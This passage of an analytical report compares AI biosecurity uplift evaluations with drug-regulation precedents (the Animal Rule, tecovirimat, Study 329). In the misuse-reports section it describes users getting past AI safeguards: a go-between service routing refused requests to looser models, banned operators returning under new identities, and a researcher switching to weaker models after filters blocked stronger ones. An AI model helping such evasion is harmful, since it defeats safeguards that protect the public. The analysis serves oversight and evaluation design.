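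The choice of stand-in can greatly change the answer. In Anthropic's planning trial, the group with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the group without it. Participants in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4 too, but their main result showed no gain. The two findings are compatible because a written plan's score doesn't measure the chance of success in the laboratory. A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain an error that would stop the project. Anthropic calls its written trials "imperfect proxies" for the real thing.

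The participants were also novices, mostly undergraduates, and nobody could join with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Novices may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. The models in this trial often gave incorrect answers on one of the core tasks, and people with AI requested the right materials at about the same rate as people without it. An expert would catch more of these mistakes and might get more out of the same model, but experts also need less help. Only a trial with experienced people could show which effect is larger, and no such trial in a physical laboratory seems to have been published.

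Written tests do point to some uplift. In Anthropic's 2026 assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, 33 PhD-level biologists took a test. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully workable. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tests as novices without it. The models alone scored higher than the novices using them. If the same is true in a laboratory, training people to use AI better could increase uplift without any change to the models.

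The third difference is the models. Hong and colleagues gave participants the best ones available in mid-2025, and two newer models came out during the trial. Developers have since released much stronger ones, and there seems to be no similar laboratory trial of any 2026 model. According to an Associated Press story carried by the Florida radio station WDBO, Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they would help sophisticated users, but that the evidence for its current models is less clear. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the newest models could do.

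The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It is weak evidence about whether AI doubled their chances, and it provides little evidence about how much a newer model would help a trained scientist. A developer that cites it to reassure the public about a 2026 model would be relying on a trial that did not test that model.

### How long it would take to notice more attacks

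Biological attacks are rare, so a change in how often they happen would take a very long time to show. Watching for an increase, as the safety board did with heart attacks, is therefore a poor substitute for the trials.

Suppose that without AI there would be $L$ attacks a year on average, and that AI multiplies this rate by $R$. Over $T$ years, the world would expect $LT$ attacks without AI and $LRT$ with it. If attacks happen independently of one another, the square root of the number of attacks has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average is. The gap between the two cases, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

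$$\frac{\sqrt{LRT} - \sqrt{LT}}{1/2} = 2\sqrt{LT}\,(\sqrt{R} - 1)$$

An observer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level needs this gap to be about 2.49. Solving for the number of years gives

$$T \approx \frac{1}{L}\left[\frac{2.49}{2(\sqrt{R} - 1)}\right]^2$$

The table applies the formula to two invented baselines.

| AI multiplies attacks by | Years to detect, at one attack a decade without AI | Years to detect, at one attack a year without AI |
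|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 310 | about 31 |
| 2 | about 90 | about 9 |
| 5 | about 10 | about 1 |
| 10 | about 3 | about 4 months |

If the baseline is one attack a decade, it would take about 90 years to notice a doubling, and by then the world would have suffered about 18 attacks instead of the expected 9. These are best-case estimates because the formula assumes that the baseline is known exactly. Nobody knows it exactly, since attacks have been rare and researchers disagree about which incidents to include. The baseline may also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a war or cheaper laboratory equipment.

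There does not seem to have been a biological attack that AI made possible, and people sometimes offer this as reassurance. It is worth something. Capable chatbots have been widely available for about four years. If attacks happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of four quiet years is

$$e^{-0.1 \times 4} \approx 67\% \qquad e^{-0.2 \times 4} \approx 45\% \qquad e^{-1 \times 4} \approx 2\%$$

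for one attack a decade, for double that rate and for ten times that rate. Four quiet years therefore count heavily against a tenfold increase. They do much less to rule out a doubling. Someone who began by thinking that a doubling and no change were equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 40%, down from 50%.

Even this gives the quiet years too much weight, because models were much weaker for most of the period. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said for the first time that it could not rule out the need for stronger protection. Counting from then leaves about 17 quiet months, which would lower the 50% only to about 47%. An attack would also take time to prepare, so today's quiet may partly reflect the models of a year or two ago.

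The rarity of attacks so far fits two explanations. A sceptic can fairly argue that very few people want to carry one out, and that better information would not make attacks more common. The other explanation is that a lack of knowledge has been holding back a few people, and only the newest models could supply it.

An attack would not settle the question either, because a single attack has no comparison group. If the police found that the attacker had asked a chatbot for help, people would blame the chatbot, perhaps rightly. But an attacker with enough skill might have succeeded without AI, just as about half of the Vioxx patients with clots, heart attacks or strokes would have had one anyway. Investigators could read the conversations and judge how much the model contributed, but their judgement would be much less certain than the result of a trial. A sensible government would still act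 without waiting for a second case.

### Misuse reports as an early signal

AI developers can see what people ask their products to do, which gives them evidence that drug companies usually lack. An attempt to misuse a model leaves a record whether or not it succeeds, and attempts should be far more common than attacks. Developers might learn from these attempts that a safety finding was wrong, long before anyone is hurt.

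Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed public example. Published in September, it covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to propaganda. Five concerned biology, and Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes several of these.

One was a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Anthropic's filters blocked the request in May. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request came through a go-between service that let people in restricted regions reach Claude and passed rejected questions to other companies' models with looser rules. Anthropic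 banned the accounts, but the operator later got back in with new identities.

In another case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. The filters blocked Anthropic's most capable models for the researcher, who continued with weaker ones. Anthropic estimated that these weaker models gave only limited uplift, mostly with data analysis and study design. A third case involved a state-associated laboratory's grant application to study the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two cases concerned toxins.

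The people involved in these cases were working scientists, and the same research can serve vaccines or weapons. Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers the cases evidence of capability, but not evidence that anyone used the work in a weapon. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The company says it chose to err on the side of caution.

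Evidence like this can correct some mistakes quickly. A developer that believed no skilled scientist would use its models for worrying research would have to change its mind after reading these cases. The cases also bear on Anthropic's February report, in which the company described applying filters less widely to work that a developer of novel weapons might do than to known weapons. Scientists with institutional support look more like the novel-weapons threat in that report than the known-weapons one. Anthropic says its newer models, including Claude Fable 5, restrict a wide range of biological questions that could serve good or bad purposes.

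Attempts are also common enough to count. In one 30-day period, Anthropic identified about 35 separate research efforts it considered potentially concerning. If that were the normal monthly rate and nothing else changed, the formula above implies that a doubling would show up in about eight days, compared with 90 years for attacks.

But other things would not stay the same. The number of cases a developer finds depends on how hard it looks and how good its filters are, so a better filter could double the count without any change in the danger. The count would fall if users learned to hide their purpose, or if they moved to a model that anyone can download and run privately, with no developer monitoring it. The go-between service in the chikungunya case was already sending rejected requests elsewhere. Anthropic could see that it had refused a request, but another model may have answered it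 minutes later. A developer can also fail to check a large part of its own traffic, as when the filters missed contractors' conversations for 11 months.

A count of attempts also does not measure uplift. Anthropic estimated that uplift was limited in the bird flu case, an informed judgement based on reading the conversations. It may well be right, but nobody knows what the researcher would have achieved without Claude.

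The same report describes a clearer signal in a case involving conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired one, and returned within hours to ask why it had apparently failed. Anthropic could therefore see that the work had reached a physical test and how the test went. None of the published accounts of the biology cases describes anything comparable, and a laboratory hiding a weapons programme would have good reason not to tell a chatbot how its experiments had gone.

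Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they are not a fair sample of what its users do. It withheld the specific biological techniques, which is easy to justify as protection against an information hazard. Its decision to withhold the names of the institutions and countries is harder to judge. A public accusation could ruin an innocent scientist, but secrecy also prevents the scientist's colleagues from explaining that the research was ordinary vaccine work. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has stopped five potential weapons projects or cut off some legitimate researchers.

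An independent reviewer could narrow this down by reading the full conversations in the five cases and a random sample of the 35 efforts from the 30-day count. The reviewer could then publish how many looked dangerous, without naming anyone or repeating the science. Anthropic says it shared findings with government authorities and other AI companies where appropriate. There does not seem to be a public account of whether any of them agreed with its reading of the cases.

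## Smallpox drugs approved without human efficacy trials

Drug regulators do not always see outcomes in patients. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, so no company can run a trial in people who have the disease, and infecting volunteers would be unethical. Governments still want a treatment because someone might use the virus as a weapon. The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018, and *Smallpox antiviral approved under FDA’s Animal Rule* (Oakes, 2021) reported the approval of a second drug, brincidofovir. The agency did not know whether either drug helps people with smallpox, so it had to estimate from animal experiments how patients would fare with and without treatment. These approvals are the closest parallel in drug regulation to judging AI uplift.

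### What the Animal Rule requires

The FDA proposed the Animal Rule in 1999 and adopted it in May 2002, a few months after the anthrax attacks in the United States. The agency explained its reasons and answered public comments one by one in *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002). The rule covers drugs for serious conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. It applies only if exposing healthy volunteers would be unethical and field trials after a real exposure have not been feasible. A company must use an ordinary approval route if one is available.

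The animal evidence has to pass four tests:

1. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the substance harms the body and how the drug prevents that harm.
2. The drug must work in more than one species whose response should predict the human one, unless a single species is a well-established model.
3. The studies must measure something clearly related to the benefit that patients want, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
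4. Data from animals and people must allow the agency to choose an effective human dose.

The FDA does not normally ask how a drug works, and it pointed out that quinine and the first smallpox vaccine both came into use before scientists accepted that germs cause disease. It does ask when a drug has no human efficacy trials, because understanding the mechanism gives some assurance that an animal result will carry over to people. One commenter thought repeated studies in one species should be enough. The FDA replied that repetition shows a result is real in that species but not whether it will hold in humans, and warned that countless treatments had worked in animals and then failed in people.

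The company still has to test the drug's safety in human volunteers. It must also submit a plan for studying the drug in patients, and carry out those studies if an emergency makes them feasible and ethical. Patients must receive a leaflet explaining that the evidence of effectiveness comes only from animals. The FDA can withdraw its approval if a later study fails to confirm the benefit or if the company does not pursue the study diligently. However, the FDA conceded that a company might not manage a timely study during an emergency, and it did not intend to make companies send investigators into areas of exposure.

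### How tecovirimat won approval

SIGA Technologies, the American company that makes tecovirimat, could not test it on animals with smallpox because no reliable animal model of the disease existed, according to Citeline's *SIGA’s Smallpox Drug Tecovirimat Looks Primed For Smooth US FDA Panel Review*. The company instead gave the drug to animals infected with related viruses: monkeys with monkeypox and rabbits with rabbitpox. At the lowest effective dose, more than 90% of the monkeys survived an infection that normally killed them. A placebo-controlled trial in 449 adult volunteers then checked the drug's safety and how much of it reached the blood, so SIGA could choose a human dose that produced levels at least as high as those that had worked in animals.

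The FDA's *Medical countermeasure news alert* (2018) announced the approval of tecovirimat (TPOXX) on 13 July 2018. ACCP's *FDA Approves TPOXX (Tecovirimat) for the Treatment of Human Smallpox Disease* reproduces the accompanying information for doctors, which stated that the drug's effectiveness against smallpox "has not been determined in humans". Anyone could see the main weakness in the evidence from the first day. Doctors who relied on Tamiflu were given no such warning, although most of its trials had never been published in full.

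European regulators later approved tecovirimat for more diseases than the FDA had. According to the review *From neglected to notoriety*, they approved it for smallpox and then, in January 2022, for mpox (formerly called monkeypox) and two other conditions. They had no human trials of the drug in mpox either.

### What happened when people caught mpox

Mpox began spreading around the world in 2022. It is caused by the same virus that infected SIGA's monkeys, so researchers could finally test the drug in people with a disease closely related to smallpox. Two large double-blind trials compared tecovirimat with a placebo. PALM007 took place in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and STOMP was international. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reported the STOMP results.

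| | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | October 2022 to July 2024 | September 2022 to late 2024 |
| Branch of the virus | Clade I, usually more severe | Clade II, usually milder |
| People randomised | 597 (295 to the drug) | 412 (275 to the drug) |
| Main result | Lesions healed in a median of 7 days with the drug and 8 with placebo | Lesions had healed by day 29 in 83% with the drug and 84% with placebo |
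| Ratio of healing rates (95% confidence interval) | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) |
| Published | April 2025 | February 2026 |

A ratio above 1 would mean lesions healed faster with the drug. Both intervals include 1, so neither trial found a clear effect, though neither rules out a modest one. STOMP's researchers stopped enrolling patients after an interim analysis found no benefit, according to ACTG (2026), the network that ran the trial. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* reports that two other trials of similar or smaller size, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also found no benefit.

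Without a placebo group, PALM007 might have made tecovirimat appear to prevent more than half of the expected deaths. Only 1.7% of the trial's patients died, while the reported death rate among mpox patients in the country was 4.6% in 2023. But death rates were similar in the drug and placebo groups, so the difference probably came from the care that all the patients received, or from which patients joined.

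In March 2026 the EMA recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox. The European Commission made this binding on 29 May, according to EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA*. The smallpox approval stayed in place.

### Why the result does not settle smallpox

The trials measured a different outcome from the animal studies. SIGA's monkeys either survived or died, whereas most people with mpox recover anyway, so the trials measured how fast their lesions healed. PALM007 was much too small to detect an effect on deaths. If 1.7% of untreated patients die and the drug halves that rate, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs

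$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.017 \times 0.983 + 0.0085 \times 0.9915)}{(0.017-0.0085)^2} \approx 2{,}700$$

people in each group, about nine times as many as PALM007 had. Smallpox is far deadlier. If it killed 30% of untreated patients, as historical outbreaks suggest, the same formula gives only about 120 people per group. A smallpox outbreak could therefore answer the question about survival with fewer patients than the mpox trials enrolled.

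Patients in the mpox trials also started treatment late, an average of six to nine days after their symptoms appeared and so even longer after exposure. According to the EMA, 83% of infected monkeys survived when treatment began four days after exposure, 50% when it began after six days, and none without treatment. In PALM007, the ratio of healing rates was 1.16 for people who began treatment within seven days of their first symptoms and 1.00 for those who began later. This difference is what one would expect if timing matters, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that it could easily be chance.

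Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, tested the timing on 32 monkeys. Treatment from day 2 after infection almost entirely prevented serious lesions, treatment from day 5 reduced them, and treatment from day 9 had little effect. But even in the groups with fewer lesions, the drug did not appear to change how long lesions took to heal. If people respond the same way, the trials may have measured an outcome that the drug could not improve. The study is weaker evidence for the drug because SIGA paid for it, SIGA employees helped design and interpret it, and the staff who counted lesions knew which animals had been treated. As another monkey study, it also cannot confirm that early treatment works in people.

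The EMA kept the smallpox approval because mpox differs from smallpox in its course and in how doctors would use the drug. That is reasonable, but the trials should still lower confidence somewhat. Suppose a regulator had been 80% sure that tecovirimat saves lives in smallpox. Suppose also that negative mpox trials had a 50% chance of occurring if it does, given the late treatment and the choice of outcome, and a 95% chance if it does not. The regulator's new estimate should be

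$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 68\%$$

These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks the mpox trials were a fairer test would lower the estimate further. A government with an estimate of 68% could still sensibly keep a stockpile, since the trials found the drug safe and there might be no other treatment.

### Criteria, data and a later test

Like someone judging an AI biosecurity finding, the FDA had to use substitute evidence to predict what would happen in an emergency it could not stage. But the FDA had three advantages.

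The FDA published its four tests years before SIGA applied, and its *Product Development Under the Animal Rule* (2015) gave companies further guidance on how to meet them. AI-bio evaluators have weaker criteria. Anthropic, for example, writes and rewords its own thresholds and chooses its own stand-in tasks.

The FDA could also require SIGA to supply data, since the company could not sell the drug as a smallpox treatment without approval. An outside evaluator such as SecureBio depends on what the AI developer agrees to show it.

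The third advantage came by chance, when an outbreak of a related disease gave researchers about a thousand patients to randomise in the two main trials. A biological attack would offer no comparable opportunity for a trial, and if attacks stayed rare, it could take decades to notice that AI had doubled their frequency.

AI evaluators have one advantage over the FDA because their substitute tests use people rather than animals. Volunteers in the 2025 laboratory trial did some of the relevant kinds of work, and researchers can repeat such a trial with a new model whenever they can pay for it. However, the harmless tasks used in these trials still differ from a real attack.

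### Could there be an "animal rule" for uplift?

Regulators could adapt the Animal Rule to AI by agreeing on stand-in tasks in advance and requiring developers to follow up later. This is an inference, since the FDA wrote the rule only for medicines. The table shows what each requirement might become.

| Animal Rule | Possible version for uplift |
|---|---|
| A mechanism that scientists understand reasonably well | A stated account of which steps stop attackers now, and how a model might help with them |
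| An effect in more than one species | Results from several stand-in tasks, with both novices and trained scientists |
| An outcome related to survival or serious illness | Completed laboratory work instead of marks for a written plan |
| Enough data to choose a human dose | Models without filters, and participants with enough time and training to use them well |
| Field studies when an emergency allows | New trials at fixed dates and whenever a much stronger model appears |
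| A leaflet stating that the evidence comes from animals | A public statement that the evidence comes from stand-in tasks, with the number of participants |

Requiring trials to measure completed work would already have made a difference, because Anthropic's planning trial showed a gain and the laboratory trial did not. A rule that accepted only written plans would be like approving a drug based on a blood test.

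The drug rule would need one major change, because it asks a company to prove that something works. A developer that wants to release a model usually needs to show that it does *not* help an attacker, and a small or badly run trial makes that easier to claim. The rule would therefore have to require a trial large enough to exclude a harmful effect. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the 2025 laboratory trial, and AI truly makes no difference, the number needed per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling with a one-sided test at the 5% level is roughly

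$$n \approx \frac{2(1-0.066)}{0.066}\left(\frac{1.645+0.84}{\ln 2}\right)^2 \approx 360$$

A trial nearly five times the size of the 2025 one would be expensive, but easier tasks with a higher success rate would reduce the number of participants needed, as long as the tasks were still hard enough to show an effect.

The duty to follow up would also need a different trigger. SIGA's duty depends on an emergency, but an uplift rule cannot wait for an attack. The release of a stronger model is a better trigger because releases are frequent and public. Researchers could also run a rough equivalent of the mpox trials by randomly giving some working laboratories access to a new model for difficult but harmless projects, then checking whether the stand-in tasks had predicted how much it helped. A poor match would cast doubt on the stand-in tasks without settling what would happen in an attack, much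 as the mpox results left open whether the drug works against smallpox.

Somebody independent would probably have to pay for a follow-up trial. The Animal Rule makes the drug company responsible for follow-up trials, but the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases helped fund both PALM007 and STOMP. SIGA paid for the later monkey study used to explain the disappointing results. An AI developer might be just as slow to fund a trial that could show its earlier reassurance was wrong.

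The idea is most plausible for known weapons, because researchers have already broken some of the relevant work into harmless laboratory tasks. It is much less plausible for novel weapons. The Animal Rule assumes scientists understand the disease well enough to choose a suitable animal, and nobody can be as confident about choosing a stand-in for a weapon that does not yet exist.

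## A reanalysed antidepressant trial and AI tests that go out of date

The mpox trials could test the FDA's judgement of tecovirimat because the drug had not changed since its approval. Researchers can also check an old finding against the original trial records. They did this with Study 329, a trial of an antidepressant in teenagers, and their reanalysis contradicted the article that had reported its results 14 years earlier. An AI-bio finding is much harder to check after so long. Developers keep replacing their models, testers move on from tests that models have mastered, and published reports rarely contain enough detail to repeat the work.

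### How researchers overturned Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, which became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, ran the trial in the 1990s at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada. It randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine (sold as Paxil), imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. The psychiatrist Martin Keller and his co-authors reported in 2001 that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

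An FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 considered it "a failed trial" because neither drug did significantly better than the placebo (Doshi, 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*). The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses. They wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, according to the New York attorney general, after a marketing campaign that presented the trial as a success. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of the drug for this age group (Retraction Watch, 2025, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*).

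As with Tamiflu, a regulator had read the evidence correctly, but that did little to change what doctors believed, and outsiders had to correct the published account. In 2013 an international group of researchers called on companies to publish abandoned trials and correct misreported ones, and wanted independent teams to do it where companies would not. GSK replied that the 2001 article was not false or misleading. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) then reanalysed the trial using the protocol the company had written before the results came in.

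The average score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 points with the placebo. The protocol treated a difference of 4 points as large enough to matter to patients. From the published standard errors of 0.81 and 0.83, a reader can work out a 95% confidence interval for the difference:

$$(10.7 - 9.1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.81^2 + 0.83^2} \approx 1.6 \pm 2.3$$

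or roughly −0.7 to 3.9 points. Paroxetine may have helped a little, but the trial makes a benefit of 4 points unlikely.

These figures matched the company's clinical study report. The 2001 article reached a different conclusion because it relied on different outcomes. The protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and the reanalysis found no significant benefit on any of them that it tested. The only significant results in the article came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. The company's report had compared the drugs with the placebo on 28 outcomes. If paroxetine did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

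$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 76\%$$

The real chance was lower because several outcomes measured the same depression and tended to move together, but this also meant that luck could make several of them significant at once. According to the company's report, its staff had included the four extra outcomes in an analysis plan before they knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan but did not get it.

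The reanalysis changed the picture of harms even more.

| | 2001 article | Company's clinical study report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events, paroxetine (93 patients) | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| The same, placebo (87 patients) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the gap arises because the 2001 article listed only side effects that affected at least 5% of patients. Much of the rest comes from coding. The company had translated doctors' descriptions into terms from an in-house dictionary, which classed suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". The reanalysts went back to the doctors' own words and recoded them without knowing which drug each patient had taken. *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, an account of how trial reporting could work better, uses this recoding to show why individual records matter.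 The reanalysts also counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drugs, and acknowledge that other reasonable choices would change the numbers.

The reanalysts were not neutral. One had been an expert witness for people suing over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another for his opinion on documents from a class action over Study 329. The original researchers, Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, replied in a letter to the BMJ, *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (2016). Readers do not have to decide whom to trust, because anyone can download the files behind the reanalysis from a public repository, as *Data from: Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury and colleagues, 2016).

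Even so, the published record has been slow to change. The journal attached an expression of concern to the 2001 article only in 2025, after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, while the journal's review was still open, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). Researchers who pool the evidence on antidepressants for adolescents still have to work around trials with unreliable data. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much such trials affect the estimates.

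### Why the old records were still usable

GSK had posted the clinical study report, including the protocol, on its website. That was enough to recheck whether the drug worked. To recheck the harms, the reanalysts also needed the case report forms, the records doctors had filled in for each patient. These came to about 77,000 pages, and GSK gave access only through a remote portal that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The reanalysts spent about 1,000 hours on the forms of 93 patients, most of whom had left the trial early. They found 23 adverse events in the paroxetine group that were not in the company's report. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they read, with no obvious pattern.

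This access was awkward, and GSK also had to approve the reanalysts' plan. But it worked, because the trial records, such as Hamilton scores, meant the same thing in 2015 as they had in the 1990s. Paroxetine was also still the same molecule, so the corrected finding applied to tablets that doctors were still prescribing.

Methods for analysing drug trials do change. When a patient left Study 329 early, the protocol treated their last score as the final one. Statisticians now prefer methods such as multiple imputation, which estimates the missing scores several times from the available data and combines the results. The BMJ's reviewers asked for this method as well, and it put paroxetine's advantage at 1.8 points instead of 1.6, which was still not significant. The reanalysts no longer had the company's dictionary of side effects, but the doctors' descriptions had survived, so they could classify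 them with the dictionary's modern replacement.

The rules for running trials have also changed. Regulators now accept adaptive designs, in which researchers can alter a trial partway through under rules they set beforehand, for example by dropping a dose. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, completed a major revision of its guideline on good clinical practice in January 2025, about eight years after the previous update. The council publishes drafts for comment before it adopts them. A researcher who reopens an old trial can therefore look up the standards of the time and compare them with today's.

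### Biology tests that models have outgrown

AI-bio tests go out of date much faster, largely because of saturation, which happens when models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research group Epoch AI, examined what eight developers had disclosed about their biological tests. Benchmarks made up four of the ten tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of the four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of the five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta mentioned testing but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run such tests.

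In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the publicly described biology benchmarks. By mid-2025, they had clearly passed the experts on most of them and were approaching full marks. Ho and Berg explain why this makes the tests less useful. A model that fails an easy test probably adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because a multiple-choice test leaves out most of the difficulty of real laboratory work. One common benchmark asks models to find errors that testers inserted into published laboratory procedures, although the correct versions are public. Once every leading model does well on such a test, its scores no longer provide reassurance or show how much the danger has grown.

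The main exception in 2025 was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. A model has to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment, often from an image, using practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Anthropic called the test saturated because its model had outscored the experts, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since 44% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

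The virology questions with images in Anthropic's report of February 2026 are very probably the same test, since SecureBio wrote them and the experts' score is identical. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, more than twice the experts' average. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the best score today is probably higher. The test can still be used to rank models, but it can no longer give the simplest reassurance by showing that a model knows less than a specialist.

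SecureBio has moved on to newer tests. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) list several that the organisation has not made public, as well as tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. They consider the relationship between any benchmark's scores and real-world risk an open question.

### What model reports leave out

If a test will be obsolete in a year or two, the developer's report has to include enough detail for someone to interpret the result later. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for this purpose after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, the scores, the comparison with humans and the interpretation. One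 of their precedents is CONSORT, the checklist for reporting randomised drug trials. The Study 329 reanalysts used a tool based on CONSORT to document where each part of their paper came from.

To handle information hazards, STREAM also lets a developer leave a dangerous detail out of its public report, give it to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement. The statement can cover one missing detail at a time, which is more useful than a general assurance that a reviewer has read everything. But STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a developer could meet it in full with a badly chosen test. The first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, not to uplift trials or red-teaming.

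Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to assess the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For the test each report described most completely, OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google's 5 of 19.

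The companies also omitted different things from reports on versions of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. They could fix much of this by each including the kind of information the others reported.

All three assessors had helped to write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own standard. They let the companies respond before settling the results, and acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. The three reports also came out before STREAM did. The assessors had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, so the scores may not describe current practice.

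Leaving out a small detail can change what a test result suggests. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests that the newer model was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must identify every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

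A simple model suggests how the harder format can reveal a difference. Suppose that each question has five statements, and that a model must judge all five correctly and independently. Then

$$0.81^5 \approx 35\% \qquad 0.85^5 \approx 44\%$$

so a model that is right about 81% of individual statements and one that is right about 85% would end up nine points apart. Real questions don't all have five statements, and a model's errors are not independent. Still, a reader who sees only two equal scores cannot tell whether the models are equally able or the format was too easy. OpenAI did name the format it used, but the recommended one was published only later, so the report could not have warned readers about the difference.

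It is harder to fill in a missing statement of what result would have changed a developer's mind. Ho and Berg noticed a puzzle in Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4. The company wrote that a fivefold increase over the control group would indicate significant additional risk, but the control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. If the score cannot exceed 100%, no result could have reached the threshold. The published description did not give the maximum score. There may be an explanation, and it is hard to see how publishing it would help an attacker.

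Reed and colleagues recommend that an AI developer publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, which it could still revise with an explanation. Study 329 shows why publishing in advance matters. The drug company's claim to have chosen its extra outcomes beforehand might be true, but nobody can check it without a dated document.

### What a later checker would need

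Study 329 suggests what an AI developer should keep. The table pairs each item with its rough equivalent in the drug trial.

| What a checker needs | Rough equivalent in Study 329 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, and which safeguards were active | Paroxetine tablets of known strength | The checker tests a different model, or mistakes a refusal for a lack of knowledge |
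| Tools, such as web search or biology software | Other drugs and therapy that patients received | A low score may reflect a missing tool |
| Prompts and other instructions | The questions doctors asked patients about side effects | A poor prompt looks like a weak model |
| Compute budget: time, length of answers and number of attempts | Dose and length of treatment | The model may have run out of time |
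| Grading rules and graders | The definition of a patient who responded to treatment | The same answers can pass or fail |
| Question set | The items on the depression scale | Nobody can judge whether the test was relevant |
| Full answers from the model | Case report forms | Nobody can regrade the answers by a better standard |

A checker who lacks one item may be unable to use the others. For example, outside critics suspected that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 too little time on a computational biology test, but they could not tell whether they were right without knowing more about the settings.

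A model's full answers to test questions deserve more attention than they usually get. The Study 329 reanalysts could correct the coding of side effects because someone had kept the doctors' original words. If a developer keeps only a score, nobody can later check whether the grader was too generous or too strict. Storing the text costs very little. Some answers may be hazardous, but a third party could hold them, as STREAM provides for other sensitive details.

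Even with a complete file, nobody could rerun the test if the model no longer existed. Developers regularly withdraw old models from sale, and outsiders cannot use a withdrawn model unless the company keeps its weights (the numbers that define it) and the software to run them. A team trying to repeat the 153-person laboratory trial exactly might already struggle to get the same models with their filters off.

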